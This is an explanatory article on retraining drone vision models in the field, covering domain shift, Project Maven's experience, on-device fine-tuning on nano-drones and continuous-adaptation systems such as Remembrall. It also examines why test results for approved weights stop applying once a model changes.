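# Fine-tuning a drone's vision model in the field, and how to verify a system that changes after approval

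## Why a drone's vision model might need to change, and why approval assumes that it does not

Many drones carry a camera, and a growing number pass its video to a neural network that finds people, vehicles or buildings. Such a network, called a perception model, works best on scenes that resemble the images its developers trained it on. Its accuracy often falls over different ground, in another season or through another camera. The developers can then train it further on images from the new place, and small computers can now do some of that training near the operating area or even aboard the drone. But an aviation regulator or a military test office examines one particular version of the model before approval, and retraining replaces it with a version that nobody has tested.

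### What the model does aboard a drone

An object detector is a common kind of perception model. It takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("vehicle", "person") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a widely used family of detectors that dates from 2016. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) recount in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* that YOLO was new because a single network predicted all the boxes and class probabilities from the full image, which made it fast enough for live video.

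Someone has to decide how confident a vision model must be in a detection before an operator sees it. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone footage, let its analysts set this threshold with a slider. According to C4ISRNET, its deputy chief, Lt. Col. Garry Floyd, told a conference in Washington that some operators might want to see only detections scored at 80 percent or higher, while others might go down to 20 percent to catch objects that a person would not normally see. The lower setting also lets more false alarms through.

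A basic detector judges each video frame on its own, so it can find an object in one frame and lose it in the next. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of Maven, described this problem in the system's first deployment, in Somalia, in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. She said the boxes marking objects flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using the software. An analyst can ignore a bad box, but the same error moves the aircraft when a drone steers by its perception model.

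### From the desert to the city

Suppose developers train a vehicle detector on images of desert roads. Nearly every bright, box-like shape in those images is a vehicle, so the network learns to treat brightness and a box-like outline as signs of a vehicle. In a city, water tanks and rooftop machinery are also bright and box-like, while many vehicles are in shadow or partly hidden by trees. The detector now raises false alarms and misses vehicles, although nothing in it has broken. When a difference between training data and field data lowers a model's accuracy, engineers call it domain shift.

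Maven ran into this problem at once. Its developers had trained the software on thousands of hours of archived drone video, but the first site had more scrub, fewer buildings, and some animals that were not in the archive. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time a few days into the trial, and about 80 percent after the team had refined it six times in about eight days. Accuracy fell further when the setting changed more. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms which had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they failed to recognise tanks, or anything in snow, until the vendors retrained them on new images, which took time. All these figures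 are rough because, by Manson's account, the project struggled to work out how to measure accuracy.

Controlled experiments support this. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tested vehicle detectors on aerial photographs from regions they had not been trained on, using image sets that included new ones from Selwyn in New Zealand and from Utah. Every set had a resolution of 12.5 centimetres per pixel, so a change of scale cannot explain the detectors' difficulty in new regions. Adding synthetic training images in the style of the new region raised a standard accuracy score by 4 to 23 percent compared with detectors trained only on the original region.

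A change of drone or camera can cause shift, as a change of terrain can. Breaking Defense (2025) reported from Ukraine that high-altitude reconnaissance drones see targets from different angles and distances than low-flying attack drones do, so footage from one may not be suitable for training the other's model, and that even the type of camera matters. An enemy can also cause shift on purpose. Russian forces have painted trucks with zebra stripes. The engineer Todd Humphreys explained in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that a detector would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and that the painters could then change the pattern. Retraining once is therefore not enough against such an opponent, and the speed of each later retraining matters.

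### How training changes a model

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its weights. Small networks have hundreds of thousands of weights, and larger ones have many millions. Running the network on a new image is called inference. Inference does not change the weights, so a drone that only runs inference lands with the same model it took off with.

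Training does alter the weights, and it needs a measure of error. In the usual supervised form, which Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, sets out for military readers, people supply the right answer for each training image, and a loss function turns the distance between that answer and the network's prediction into one number. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient step moves each weight the other way:

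new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the step size. To find the gradient, the program runs the image forwards through the network to get the output and the loss, then works backwards from the last layer to the first, a procedure called back-propagation.

A toy detector with two weights shows how fine-tuning works. For each patch of an image, it measures how box-like the outline is and how bright the patch is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies these measurements by its weights, 0.5 and 0.4, and adds the results. A score of 0.6 or more means "vehicle". A white water tank in the city measures 1 on both scales and scores 0.9, so the detector wrongly reports a vehicle. An analyst labels the tank "not a vehicle", which makes the correct score 0. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is 0.9 for each weight. With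 a learning rate of 0.2, both weights fall by 0.18, to 0.32 and 0.22. The tank now scores 0.54, which is below the threshold, so the detector no longer reports it as a vehicle.

Fine-tuning applies a limited number of such steps, using a small amount of new data, to a network that has already completed its main training. In *Training on the Fly*, Cereda, Giusti and Palossi (2024) fine-tuned a model on the processor of a palm-sized drone and compared four versions of fine-tuning: updating every layer, only the last layer, only the biases (the constants that each layer adds), or only the normalisation layers.

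Normalisation layers keep the values that flow through a network in a steady range. Each one subtracts a mean from its input, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. In batch normalisation, the common type, the mean and standard deviation used during inference are stored averages from the training images. If those images showed sand, the averages don't fit snow, which is far brighter. Software can recompute them from incoming frames without labels or gradient steps, so adjusting them in the field is tempting. There are few of these averages, but changing them can change any detection because every later layer uses the normalised values.

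### Where a model can change

The training computer can be in any of four places, and each gives people a different opportunity to inspect the new model before anyone relies on it.

The first option is to retrain the model at a central site far from the operation, as early Maven did. An analyst who saw the software mistake a palm tree for a person pressed a button marked "train AI", which captured the frames before and after the mistake. Staff outside the theatre relabelled the frames, the developer retrained the model, and the team sent it back within about a day, according to Floyd. At a central site, the developer, an independent test team and the approving authority can all examine the new version, using all the test data they have. The drawback is having to send the footage out and the model back.

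A ground node is a computer near the operating area that retrains models and sends them to drones. Scaleout, a company that has worked with the Swedish Air Force, builds software for this. Engineers or operators at the site can test a new version and reject it, but they will usually have fewer specialists and less test data than a central laboratory. The authority that gave the original approval is probably somewhere else.

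A drone can also retrain its own model after landing. A person can still check the updated model before the next take-off if the rules require it and someone can connect to the aircraft and run a test. If the drone has landed far from its crew, or takes off again by itself, nobody checks the update.

That opportunity disappears when the model is updated in flight. The new weights may process the next frame a fraction of a second later, so only other software aboard can check them before use. In the TechRadar interview *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*, Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, said that small drones typically run inference in flight, while retraining and approval happen on the ground. He said uncontrolled retraining in mid-mission "creates serious assurance problems". Hellander sells the ground-based alternative, but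 his distinction between inference and retraining still helps in reading loosely worded reports, because in most cases a drone that "uses AI in flight" is running a model whose weights stay fixed until it lands.

### Why a test result belongs to one set of weights

Verification means producing evidence that a system meets its stated requirements, such as finding 95 of every 100 vehicles from a given height in daylight. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance of that evidence; armed forces may call it approval or accreditation. Both depend on a description of the conditions in which the system has to work, called its operational design domain. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of cameras that watch for drones, defines this domain as the range of visual, environmental and operational conditions in which detection must stay reliable, and warns that performance can drop sharply outside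 it.

Holland Michel (2021) argued in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in use exactly as they did in testing. This applies even to a model that never changes, and retraining adds a separate problem. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace which functions depend on an altered line and retest those. Changes to a neural network cannot be isolated in this way. A convolutional layer, the standard building block of many image networks, applies the same small set of weights at every position in every image, so an adjustment made for rooftops also affects how the layer processes roads. The approval tests were run with the old weights, so their results do not measure how the retrained model performs.

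The toy detector shows the effect when it is tested on the desert again. A truck there measures 1 for outline and 0.5 for brightness. Before the update, it scored 0.7 and the detector correctly identified it. With the new weights, it scores 0.43 and the detector misses it. The analyst's correction concerned a water tank, and the new data contained no trucks, but the detector uses the same two weights to score both objects.

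*Stiffness* (2019) gives the general rule. If a small gradient step on example 1 changes the weights, the loss on example 2 changes by approximately

−(learning rate) × (gradient for example 1 · gradient for example 2)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. When the gradients point in similar directions, the step helps both examples. When they point in opposing directions, it helps the first and harms the second. For the tank and the truck the sum is −0.405, so the formula predicts that the truck's loss will rise by 0.081. The real rise is 0.117, because a learning rate of 0.2 is too large for the approximation to be exact.

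Full-sized detectors behave this way too. Liezenga and colleagues fine-tuned six versions of YOLO and two detectors of a different design on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs. They then tested the detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage that no developer could have used for training. Across model types, fine-tuning improved detection from the air and harmed detection from the ground. The aerial footage came from France and the ground footage from Norway, so part of the loss may be due to location rather than camera angle.

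Fine-tuning does not always cause such harm. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) describes a YOLO detector that its developers fine-tuned to recognise fruit while keeping its original output layers alongside the new ones. Its score on COCO, the benchmark of everyday objects on which it was first trained, stayed at about 36.7 percent even when they retrained many of the shared layers. The developers could only know this by running the COCO test again.

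A model's average accuracy can hold steady or rise even as an update introduces new mistakes. Suppose an old model is right on 900 of 1,000 test images and its successor on 920. The successor may have corrected 60 old mistakes and made 40 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these new mistakes negative flips, and defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test images that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, here 4 percent. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that a slight shift in the boundary between two classes can overturn even confident, correct predictions. An approving authority that sees only the rise from 90 to 92 percent cannot tell which 40 images the new model newly gets wrong, or whether they all show the same kind of vehicle.

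### What to ask of any model that changes

Hellander's standard for a battlefield system is that its owner should know which model ran on each platform, what produced it, what its limits were and who approved it. The same four questions apply to a model that changes in the field.

- What changes? An update may touch every weight, a single layer or only the stored averages in the normalisation layers, and it may reach one aircraft or a whole fleet.
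- What signal drives the change? A person may have labelled the new images, or the drone may compute a loss from its own sensors. A gradient step follows a wrong signal as readily as a right one.
- Who or what checks the result, and does the check come before the new weights are in use or after?
- What happens if the update is wrong? An analyst may see a stray box on a screen, or an aircraft may turn towards the wrong object. Much then depends on whether the drone still carries the approved model and can switch back to it in time.

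## A palm-sized drone fine-tuned on 512 images

Onboard fine-tuning is hard on the smallest drones because their processors have about a thousandth of the memory and computing power found on larger drones. Cereda and colleagues, whose four versions of fine-tuning are described above, used a nano-drone about ten centimetres across that weighs less than 50 grams. They retrained its vision model on 512 images from a new setting, then flew the drone with the retrained model in front of a walking person. They call this the first real-world demonstration of on-device learning aboard a nano-drone.

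That claim needs a small qualification, because a 19-gram flapping-wing drone had already learned on board in 2016. Cereda, Rusci and colleagues note this in *On-device Self-supervised Learning of Visual Perception Tasks aboard Hardware-limited Nano-quadrotors* (March 2024), the predecessor to *Training on the Fly*. The 2016 drone's network had a single layer and 24 weights, while the one in *Training on the Fly* has nine layers and about 304,000 weights and learns by ordinary back-propagation.

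### The task and the chips

The drone has to stay a fixed distance in front of a person, facing them, while they walk around. Its camera takes greyscale frames of 160 by 96 pixels. From each frame, the network estimates the person's pose as four numbers: how far ahead they are, how far to the side, how far up or down, and which way they are turned relative to the drone. A filter smooths the estimates over time, and a controller converts them into speed commands with no human check.

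The network, PULP-Frontnet, has eight convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. Inference on one frame takes 14.3 million multiply-and-add operations. A training step on the same frame takes 53.1 million if it updates every layer, because training runs backwards through the network as well as forwards.

The drone is a Crazyflie 2.1, a commercial model that flies for up to seven minutes on a charge. One small processor handles flight control. An add-on board carries the camera, 8 MB of memory and the GAP8, a low-power chip with eight cores that share the network's calculations. The GAP8 can run the network 48 times a second on less than a tenth of a watt, but only with whole-number arithmetic. Training needs fractional numbers, which the GAP8 has no circuits for, so it has to emulate them in software at about a tenth of the speed.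 Its successor, the GAP9, has those circuits and runs at about twice the clock speed. Nobody sold a GAP9 board for the Crazyflie when Cereda and colleagues did their experiments, so all their flights used the GAP8.

### Four ways to update the network

Memory limits training on such a chip more than electricity does. To compute a weight's gradient, the program multiplies the weight's input by an error signal from the later layers, so it must keep each layer's input in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer. The network adds a bias instead of multiplying by it, so the bias's gradient is the error signal itself and the program can discard the input.

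Cereda and colleagues compared the four kinds of update on recorded flights. Each error below is an average over the four outputs, and it has no single unit because three outputs are distances in metres and one is an angle in radians.

| Part of the network updated | Weights changed | Memory per image (kB) | Operations per image (millions) | Error after training on true poses | Error after self-supervised training |
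|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| All layers | 304,400 | 2,074 | 53.1 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Normalisation layers (learned scales and offsets) | 1,000 | 604 | 38.8 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Biases | 500 | 18 | 38.7 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Last layer | 7,700 | 32 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Updating only the biases saves nearly all the memory but little computation, because the error signal still has to travel back through every layer. Updating only the last layer saves both. The eight earlier layers stay fixed, so their output for a given image never changes. The drone can compute this output once, when it takes the picture, and keep it instead of the picture. The output is a list of 1,920 numbers, called features, which the last layer combines into the four outputs using 4 × 1,920 = 7,680 weights and four biases.

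The saving matters because 512 images almost fill the board's memory. At one byte per pixel or feature:

- one image takes 160 × 96 = 15,360 bytes, and 512 images take 7,864,320 bytes, which the paper gives as 7.8 MB;
- one feature list takes 1,920 bytes, and 512 lists take 983,040 bytes, or about 1 MB.

The lists are an eighth of the size of the images, a reduction of 87.5 percent. The paper reports 98.1 percent, which does not follow from these figures.

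The error figures come from 4,700 images of three people. For each person, the researchers fine-tuned on 128 seconds of continuous video at four frames a second, which gives the 512 images. They discarded the 25 seconds between the training and test segments so that the test frames would not be near-copies of the training frames. They also compared two starting models. The one trained on 2,600 real photographs began with an error of 0.50, which fell to 0.35 after fine-tuning on true poses. The one trained on 75,000 simulated images began at 0.61 but fell to 0.27. The researchers continued with the second model, which apparently adapted better because its original training set was larger and more varied.

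Part of the improvement was specific to the person the model was fine-tuned on. When the researchers tested it on someone else in the same environment, the error was 0.38 instead of 0.27. That was still well below 0.61, but testing only on the original person would have overstated how well the drone follows others.

### A loss without labels

The figures for true poses come from a motion-capture system, a set of fixed cameras that measures positions in a laboratory to the millimetre. A drone in the field has no such system. Cereda and colleagues therefore trained with a loss made of two parts:

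loss = task term + state-consistency term

The task term covers frames where the person's pose is known. As in ordinary supervised training, it is the average absolute difference between the known pose and the network's estimate.

The state-consistency term covers pairs of frames taken a short time apart, two seconds in the best version, and it needs no known pose. It needs odometry instead, which is the drone's estimate of its own movement. The Crazyflie works this out from motion sensors, a laser that measures height, and a small downward sensor that tracks how the floor slides past. Reduced to distance along a straight line, the term is

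inconsistency = | p₂ − (p₁ − d + m) |

where p₁ and p₂ are the network's estimates of the distance to the person in the two frames, d is how far the drone moved towards the person, and m is how far the person moved away.

Suppose the network estimates that a motionless person is 2.0 metres away, and the drone then flies half a metre towards them. The second estimate should be 1.5 metres. If it is 1.7, the inconsistency is 0.2 metres, and a gradient step changes the weights to reduce it, without anyone having to measure the true distance. But if both estimates are 0.3 metres too long, the errors cancel and the inconsistency does not change. The term can therefore reduce errors that vary from frame to frame, but it may not remove a constant offset.

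When the movements of both drone and person were known exactly, the state-consistency term alone produced 93 percent of the improvement that true poses had produced. Simulated odometry errors lowered this to 85 percent. However, odometry measures only the drone's movement, d, and the drone has no independent measurement of the person's movement, m.

### How the model learned to give one answer

Cereda and colleagues tried the shortcut of setting m to zero, which assumes that the person stands still. People walked about in their recordings, and the model ended up returning the same pose for every image. Perfect odometry did not help, so the problem was the assumption about the person rather than the sensors.

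The formula suggests a mechanism, though the researchers do not explain it in detail. Suppose the drone hovers while the person steps back from 2.0 to 2.5 metres. Correct estimates add 0.5 to the loss, because it counts the real step as an inconsistency. Estimating 2.0 metres twice adds nothing. The researchers had also played image pairs backwards, so that the person's movements averaged out to zero. But a step back and a step forward each add 0.5 to the loss instead of cancelling out. Training can therefore push the model towards a constant answer, a form of the wider failure called collapse. Because the loss goes down as this happens, the operator could not have relied on it to spot the problem.

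Adding known poses for a few frames repaired the model. The researchers propose that the person move to an agreed pose, such as one metre in front of the drone and facing it, and stand still. The drone then moves around them and uses odometry to work out the pose in each new frame. They repeat this from several starting places. To test this on existing recordings, the researchers applied the task term to 32 of the 512 frames and the state-consistency term to all of them. A model that always gives one answer cannot match 32 different known poses, and the known distances also discourage a constant offset. When training updated every layer, the error fell from 0.61 to 0.43, about half the improvement that true poses had brought.

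The method therefore needs no laboratory, but it is self-supervised only with help from a cooperative person who knows where to stand. A drone looking for vehicles in hostile territory has no such helper.

### Thirty-one flights

For the flight tests, Cereda and colleagues chose an environment and a person quite different from those in the initial training. They recorded 512 new frames and produced eight fine-tuned models, one for each combination of update type and training signal. They flew the drone three times with each of these models and each of the two starting models, and once using the person's exact position from motion capture. The person walked a set path in a six-metre-square arena, and a run ended early if the person left the camera's view or the drone left the arena.

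| Model steering the drone | Path completed (%) | Horizontal position error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Motion capture, no vision model | 100 | 0.18 |
| Real photographs, not fine-tuned | 0 | 2.68* |
| Simulated images, not fine-tuned | 91 | 1.05* |
| True poses, all layers | 100 | 0.70 |
| True poses, normalisation layers | 76 | 0.60* |
| True poses, biases | 100 | 0.72 |
| True poses, last layer | 100 | 0.67 |
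| Self-supervised, all layers | 92 | 1.03* |
| Self-supervised, normalisation layers | 100 | 1.00 |
| Self-supervised, biases | 100 | 0.99 |
| Self-supervised, last layer | 100 | 0.78 |

An asterisk marks an average that includes a run cut short. The model trained on real photographs backed away from the person at once and completed none of the path. The simulator-trained model finished two of its three runs. Among the fine-tuned models, only the one whose normalisation layers were trained on true poses had a run cut short. The researchers stopped one of its three runs because the drone came too close to the person. Its average error of 0.60 metres was the lowest of any vision model, but the shortened run makes that figure hard to compare with the others.

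One self-supervised model also failed a run, but the paper is inconsistent about which. The researchers first name the model with updated biases, but in the next sentence they write that the all-layers model drifted out of the arena. It was probably the all-layers model, because the table gives it 92 percent with an asterisk and the bias model 100 percent without one. The text also gives the distance the drone had to keep as 1.3 metres in one place and 1.5 in another.

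The main result is a 26 percent drop in position error, from 1.05 metres with the simulator-trained model to 0.78 with the self-supervised last-layer model. The other three self-supervised models improved by 6 percent at most. Each model made three flights, with no published spread between them, so it is hard to tell how much of the last-layer model's advantage was luck. Later flights with the same type of network suggest that the error depends on much besides the weights. In *NanoCockpit* (2026), a study of software for nano-drones, PULP-Frontnet without field fine-tuning followed a person with an error of 0.96 metres at 12 frames a second and 0.80 at 48. The person and setting may have differed, so the 0.80 can't be compared directly with the 0.78. But raising the frame rate alone cut the error by 0.16 metres, more than half of the improvement credited to fine-tuning.

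The flights also reversed the ranking from the recorded images, where the last-layer update had been the least accurate of the four with either training signal. In the air, it had the lowest error among the self-supervised models, and with true poses it also beat the all-layers model. Someone choosing a model by its error on recordings would therefore not have chosen the one that flew best. The researchers said the last-layer update did best with self-supervision because the other models could not estimate which way the person had turned. Their own scores for that output do not support this explanation, since the last-layer and bias models tied at 15.8 percent and the all-layers model reached 21.1.

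### Were the new weights computed aboard?

In the 2024 papers, researchers measured training on the chips and flew drones with fine-tuned models, but it is not clear that the same drone ever did both. The March predecessor had no flights. Cereda, Rusci and colleagues estimated training times from the number of operations and pictured the drone landing to save energy while it trained. On the GAP8, they expected five passes through 512 images to take about 87 minutes for all layers, about 63 for the normalisation layers or biases, and nearly 23 for the last layer.

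*Training on the Fly* measured last-layer training on both chips. The GAP8 needed 6.6 seconds at 102 milliwatts. The GAP9 needed 511 milliseconds at 38 milliwatts, or 785 milliseconds at 19 milliwatts in its most energy-efficient setting. The earlier estimate for the GAP9 was 32 seconds, and much of the reduction comes from storing features instead of running every image through the whole network again. These times exclude data collection, which takes 128 seconds at four frames a second and uses almost a third of a battery charge. The predecessor found that, for the same number of images, a longer flight with fewer pictures per second works better. Halving the flight time raised the error by 26.7 percent, while halving the frame rate raised it by 9.8 percent.

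The researchers write that they fine-tuned eight models and deployed them on the GAP8 for the flights, but they do not state which computer calculated the weights. For the all-layers models it was almost certainly not the drone, because the stored images and the 2 MB of working data together exceed the board's 8 MB. The four models trained on true poses also needed measurements from outside the aircraft. The GAP8 could have trained the self-supervised last-layer model in under seven seconds, but the paper does not report that it did so before the flights. A later paper that Cereda and Palossi wrote with Nadalini, Rusci and colleagues (2025), *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs*, describes the 2024 method as updating the network without outside computers, but this description of the method does not establish what happened before each flight.

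Each model finished fine-tuning before it flew its three runs, and nothing in the paper indicates that any model changed in the air. The experiment shows that the chip can do the training and that some fine-tuned models fly better. It gives no evidence about a drone whose weights change while it is following someone.

### What a verifier would notice

During the initial training, the researchers used separate validation images to pick the best version of the model. They dropped this step in fine-tuning. The program makes five passes through the data without saving checkpoints (intermediate copies of the weights) and keeps only the final weights, even if an earlier pass produced a better model.

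The researchers give limited memory as the reason. This makes sense for a full update, because one checkpoint takes about 1.2 MB and the images already fill most of the board's memory. The reason is much weaker for an update to the last layer alone, whose 7,684 weights and biases take about 31 kB in full precision, so five checkpoints would fit in 154 kB. The drone could also hold back a few of its 32 frames with known poses and use them to choose among the checkpoints. The approved weights start out in the board's permanent memory, so restoring them should be simple if the software does not overwrite them, but the researchers describe no test that would trigger doing so.

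After training, software changes the weights again so that the network runs quickly. It converts each one from a fractional number to one of 256 whole-number levels, a step called quantisation. The settings for this step fix the size of each level and the largest value that can be represented. Cereda and colleagues reused the original model's settings because fine-tuning had not much changed the overall scale of the weights. This held for their models, but training on other images could push a weight past the largest value. If that value is 1.0, a retrained weight of 1.3 will be converted as if it were 1.0. A program could check for such cases in a single pass through the last layer. Any test of an update should therefore use the converted weights, since the drone flies with those.

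If only the last layer of PULP-Frontnet is updated, as in some flight controllers that learn in the air, the first eight layers stay exactly as approved. A laboratory could therefore compute the features of its approval images once and load them onto the drone. The features of a thousand images would take about 1.9 MB and would fit beside the training data. After each update, the drone could then repeat part of its approval test before taking off. The researchers did not use this check, which would catch worse performance in conditions that the approval images cover, but not mistakes peculiar to the new place.

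### Follow-up work since 2024

Later studies remove some of these limits. Nadalini and colleagues use a second sensor to supply the labels, so nobody has to stand in a known place. Their network has 107,000 weights and estimates the distance to everything in a camera image. In a new environment, the device switches on a small depth sensor, which measures distance on a grid of eight by eight points, and trains the network on those measurements. A GAP9 board that fits on a Crazyflie collected 3,000 images and fine-tuned the network in a total of 17.8 minutes, and the typical error fell from 4.9 metres to 0.6. The training ran on the device itself, but it is unclear whether it did in the 2024 flights. The process still takes more than twice as long as the Crazyflie can fly on a charge, and the sensor reaches only four metres.

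The state-consistency term is better justified when the target cannot move. *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Visual 3D Pose Estimation of Nano-drone Racing Gates* (Carlotti, Antonazzi and colleagues, 2026) used it to adapt a simulator-trained model to real racing gates. The team includes all three researchers behind *Training on the Fly*. A gate stands still, so m really is zero, and a model that always gave one answer would be penalised whenever the drone moved. The average distance error fell from 52 centimetres to 26, but the constant offset did appear, and the researchers had to remove it using images in which the gate's position was known. They calculated the correction from the whole test set, so calibrating with a few images in the field might leave larger errors. They also went back to choosing the best weights on a validation set, but its images had no pose labels, so this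 choice could not detect the offset either. The adapted model runs aboard the Crazyflie, but the paper reports only inference there.

A network can lose old skills even when an update changes only its last layers. Kröger, Cioflan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On-Device Federated Continual Learning* with a small face-recognition network on the GAP9, training only its last convolutional layer and its classifier. The network began with four people and learned three more in each of two sessions. With plain fine-tuning, its accuracy over all the faces fell from 65 percent to 29 and then to 22. Recognising ten people is harder than recognising four, but a network trained on all ten at once reached 56 percent, so most of the fall came from forgetting. Adding two terms to the loss raised the final accuracy to 46 percent. One reduced the difference between the network's outputs for newly learned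 faces and its outputs for earlier ones, leaving out the output for the correct face. The other penalised weights for moving far from their average across the three devices that trained together.

Larger training jobs still take far longer than a nano-drone can fly. In *Tiny-DroNeRF* (2026), Carboni, Cereda and colleagues needed 97 minutes to train a network on the GAP9 to reconstruct a scene in 3D.

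A heavier drone can carry enough computing power to learn as it flies. For *On-Device Self-Supervised Learning of Low-Latency Monocular Depth from Only Events*, Hagenaars, Wu and colleagues (2024) at Delft University of Technology built an 800-gram drone with a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer with a graphics processor, and an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full frames. The drone estimated depth about 30 times a second, used the estimates to steer around obstacles, and updated the network's weights after every tenth estimate. The computation drew about 9 watts, more than 200 times the power of last-layer training on the GAP9. With learning switched on, the drone flew about 30 percent further between interventions by a safety pilot than with the pre-trained model alone. The researchers also tested saved checkpoints on a separate recording with the obstacles in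 other places, and the depth error fell within two minutes' worth of learning. However, each update took effect in flight without having to pass such a test, so the safety pilot was the protection against a bad update.

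## Continuous adaptation on larger drone computers: Remembrall and AdaptFly

A drone weighing about a kilogram can carry a computer like the Delft team's Jetson, which has a small graphics processor (GPU). Researchers have proposed two ways to use such computers against domain shift. Remembrall, from Princeton University, retrains a model's weights every half minute. AdaptFly, from South China University of Technology, keeps the weights fixed and changes extra inputs called prompts. Both raise average accuracy on recorded images. An approving authority would also want to know how bad a single update can be, but there is much less evidence on that.

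### Short of computation, not of memory

A drone's computer usually puts the processor cores and the GPU on one chip with shared memory, whereas a server's GPU is a separate card with its own memory. As Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues explain in *Remembrall* (2026), adding memory to such a chip raises its power draw only a little, while adding computing units greatly increases both power draw and heat. These chips therefore often have less than a tenth of a server GPU's computing capacity but a relatively large memory. They also lack the circuits that let a server GPU run two jobs at once, so inference has to stop while the GPU trains.

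Earlier systems for continuous retraining were designed to use a server. Ekya (Bhardwaj, Xia and colleagues, 2022) runs on servers near the cameras. It keeps retraining the latest model and divides the GPU's time between training and inference. RECL (Khani, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2023) stores a library of earlier models, uses a small neural network to find the ones that suit the current scene, and fine-tunes the best of them. The cameras only run inference, and the server does the rest.

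Ramanujam and colleagues ran both systems on a Jetson Nano, an older and weaker computer than the Delft team's. Ekya spent 84 percent of GPU time on retraining in the median video, and RECL spent 71 percent on maintaining its library. This left little time for processing the video, and median accuracy was 60 percent lower for Ekya and 54 percent lower for RECL than on a server GPU. The test favoured the older systems, because the researchers gave Ekya the best possible division of time and left out RECL's storage and selection overhead.

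### How Remembrall retrains

Two scenes that look different can still produce similar features inside a network, because lighting and texture change more than outlines and layout do. If the models for different scenes have much in common, a drone can store the common part once and train only the difference. Remembrall therefore keeps two copies of the same network in memory: a base model, which accumulates what the scenes share, and a specialised model, which handles the current scene. The software then repeats this loop:

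1. The specialised model processes about 15 frames a second. Meanwhile, the ordinary processor cores collect possible training samples and skip objects whose features resemble those already collected.
2. Every 30 seconds, inference stops. The base model examines the collected samples, and the program keeps the 5 percent about which the base model is least certain. A larger model labels them.
3. The program copies the base model and fine-tunes the copy on these samples. After each pass, it weighs the latest gain in accuracy against how much the scene has changed in the meantime, and stops when further training is not worth the delay. Most sessions take two to six seconds.
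4. The copy becomes the new specialised model, and inference resumes.
5. The processor cores move the base model part of the way towards the new specialised model.

The last step is an interpolation, applied to every weight:

new base = (1 − ε) × old base + ε × specialised model

The program sets ε to 0.3 if the scene resembles the previous one and to 0.05 if it doesn't. A weight that is 0.50 in the base model and 0.70 in the specialised model becomes 0.56 in the first case and 0.51 in the second. The smaller step limits the damage from a short-lived scene such as a tunnel. To test this, the researchers joined 30-second clips of different places into 50 artificial videos. After one clip of an unfamiliar place, a version without this protection did worse when the first place returned, but Remembrall recovered.

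The loop never compares the new specialised model with the old one to keep the better of the two. If accuracy dropped, the training session would end, but inference would resume with whatever weights the training had reached. RECL has a safety checker that tests the current model, the latest retrained model and about ten models from the library on newly labelled frames, then sends the most accurate to the camera. A server can run these tests while the camera keeps working, but a Jetson Nano produces no detections while its GPU runs them.

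### Labels from a larger model

*DIALER* (2026) describes continuous-learning systems in which a large, slow "teacher" model labels a small share of the incoming frames and the small model trains on those labels. Remembrall uses ResNeXt101 as the teacher for naming objects and YOLOv4 as the teacher for drawing boxes around them, so no person labels anything in this loop. The paper gives no separate figure for the time or memory a teacher needs on the Nano.

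A teacher can suffer from domain shift too, and the small model then learns its mistakes. Ramanujam and colleagues could not detect this in their experiments because they measured accuracy against the teachers' labels. If the teacher and the small model both missed a zebra-striped truck, the small model's measured accuracy would not fall.

The researchers tested Remembrall on more than 50 hours of drone and dashcam video from YouTube, without flying a drone. They fed the video to a standalone Jetson Nano and to a weaker chip of a kind found in dashcams. Remembrall's median accuracy in naming objects was between 64 and 74 percent, depending on the network and the chip. That was 43 to 45 percent higher than Ekya's and 18 to 27 percent higher than RECL's. It is unclear from the text whether these differences are percentage points or relative gains.

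The comparison also lacks a model that keeps its approved weights and never retrains. Such a model could use the whole GPU for inference. The results show that Remembrall adapts far more efficiently than Ekya or RECL on this chip, but not how much a drone would gain over keeping the approved weights.

### Thirty-eight percent from the random seed

Training on a handful of samples is fast, but the result depends heavily on which samples the program picks. Before settling on a selection method, Ramanujam and colleagues trained on samples drawn at random from a new scene. They repeated the experiment 100 times, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Accuracy varied by up to 38 percent. If that means percentage points, one seed could produce a model that gets 75 of 100 objects right, and another a model that gets only 37 right.

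This is the largest variation they saw, and it comes from a method they rejected. But they did not publish the same test for the finished system, whose selection method still involves chance. The error bars in their results show how accuracy differs between videos, not between seeds.

This complicates verification, because a test of one retrained model is evidence about only one of the many models that retraining could produce. If the drone records the seed, the samples and the starting weights, an investigator may be able to rebuild the model after an accident. But the record can't be used before take-off to predict which model the drone will end up with. Fixing the seed in advance would not help much, because a slightly different flight path supplies different frames.

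An authority could instead approve the update procedure after testing it with many random seeds. If it runs 100 updates and every resulting model passes, it can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. A drone that retrains every 30 seconds makes 120 updates an hour, so that result would still be consistent with three or four failures an hour.

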